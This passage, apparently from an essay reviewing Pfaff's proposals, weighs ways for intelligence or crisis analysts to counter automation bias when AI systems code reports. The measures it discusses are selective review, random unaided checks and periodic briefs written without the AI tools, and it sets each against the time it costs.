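These measures are sensible, but Pfaff doesn't test any of them or say how much time they would take. Required dissent can become a formality, with a colleague adding the same paragraph of doubts to every paper. It is more likely to work if the dissenter uses the original reports and hasn't read the AI's summary. Several models may also repeat the same ministry statement. A short course on AI might even increase over-reliance, as Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest.

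Regular unaided work preserves skill more directly. The 85 daily random checks already provide some of this practice, because the checkers code each report without seeing the system's answer. If ten analysts share the checks, each codes eight or nine reports a day. Junior staff should do some of this work and then discuss their disagreements with an experienced colleague.

Coding single reports doesn't preserve analysts' ability to assess a whole crisis, however. Once a month, a team could write its weekly brief without the AI tools and compare it with the system's version. The exercise would show what each version had missed and prepare the team for an outage or a supplier's withdrawal. The brief would take longer that week, so managers would have to plan for the delay instead of cancelling the exercise whenever staff are busy.

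### Whether these measures cancel the gain in speed

Governments buy these systems largely to save time, and nearly every measure here uses up some of the time saved. If every analyst had to form a view on every record, open every link and wait for a colleague to settle disagreements, the system would save little time over coding the reports by hand.

The slow measures take much less analyst time when the agency applies them selectively. In the review-queue example, suppose that reviewing a record takes three minutes and coding one from scratch for the random check takes six. The 300 reviews take 15 hours and the 85 checks take 8.5, so three analysts can do both in a day. Reviewing all 2,000 records would take 100 hours, or more than 12 analysts. Selective review saves about three-quarters of that time and still roughly halves the error rate compared with reviewing nothing.

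Reviewing everything, with the same 80% success rate, would reduce the error rate further, from 3.1% to 1.2%. Whether that is worth nine more analysts depends on the use. It probably isn't for a general map of unrest, but it may be for a list of alleged war crimes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the study of doctors who examine tissue samples, time pressure appeared to make the errors caused by automation bias more serious. The bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. Pfaff expects analysts with tight deadlines or heavy workloads to accept AI-generated content uncritically.

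The objection is strongest for urgent warnings. An embassy that needs staff to stay indoors can send the alert at once, marked as unconfirmed, and correct it later if necessary. It shouldn't wait for two independent analysts. A weekly paper on why the army moved can usually wait for an analyst to read the main reports and record a view before opening the AI's draft.
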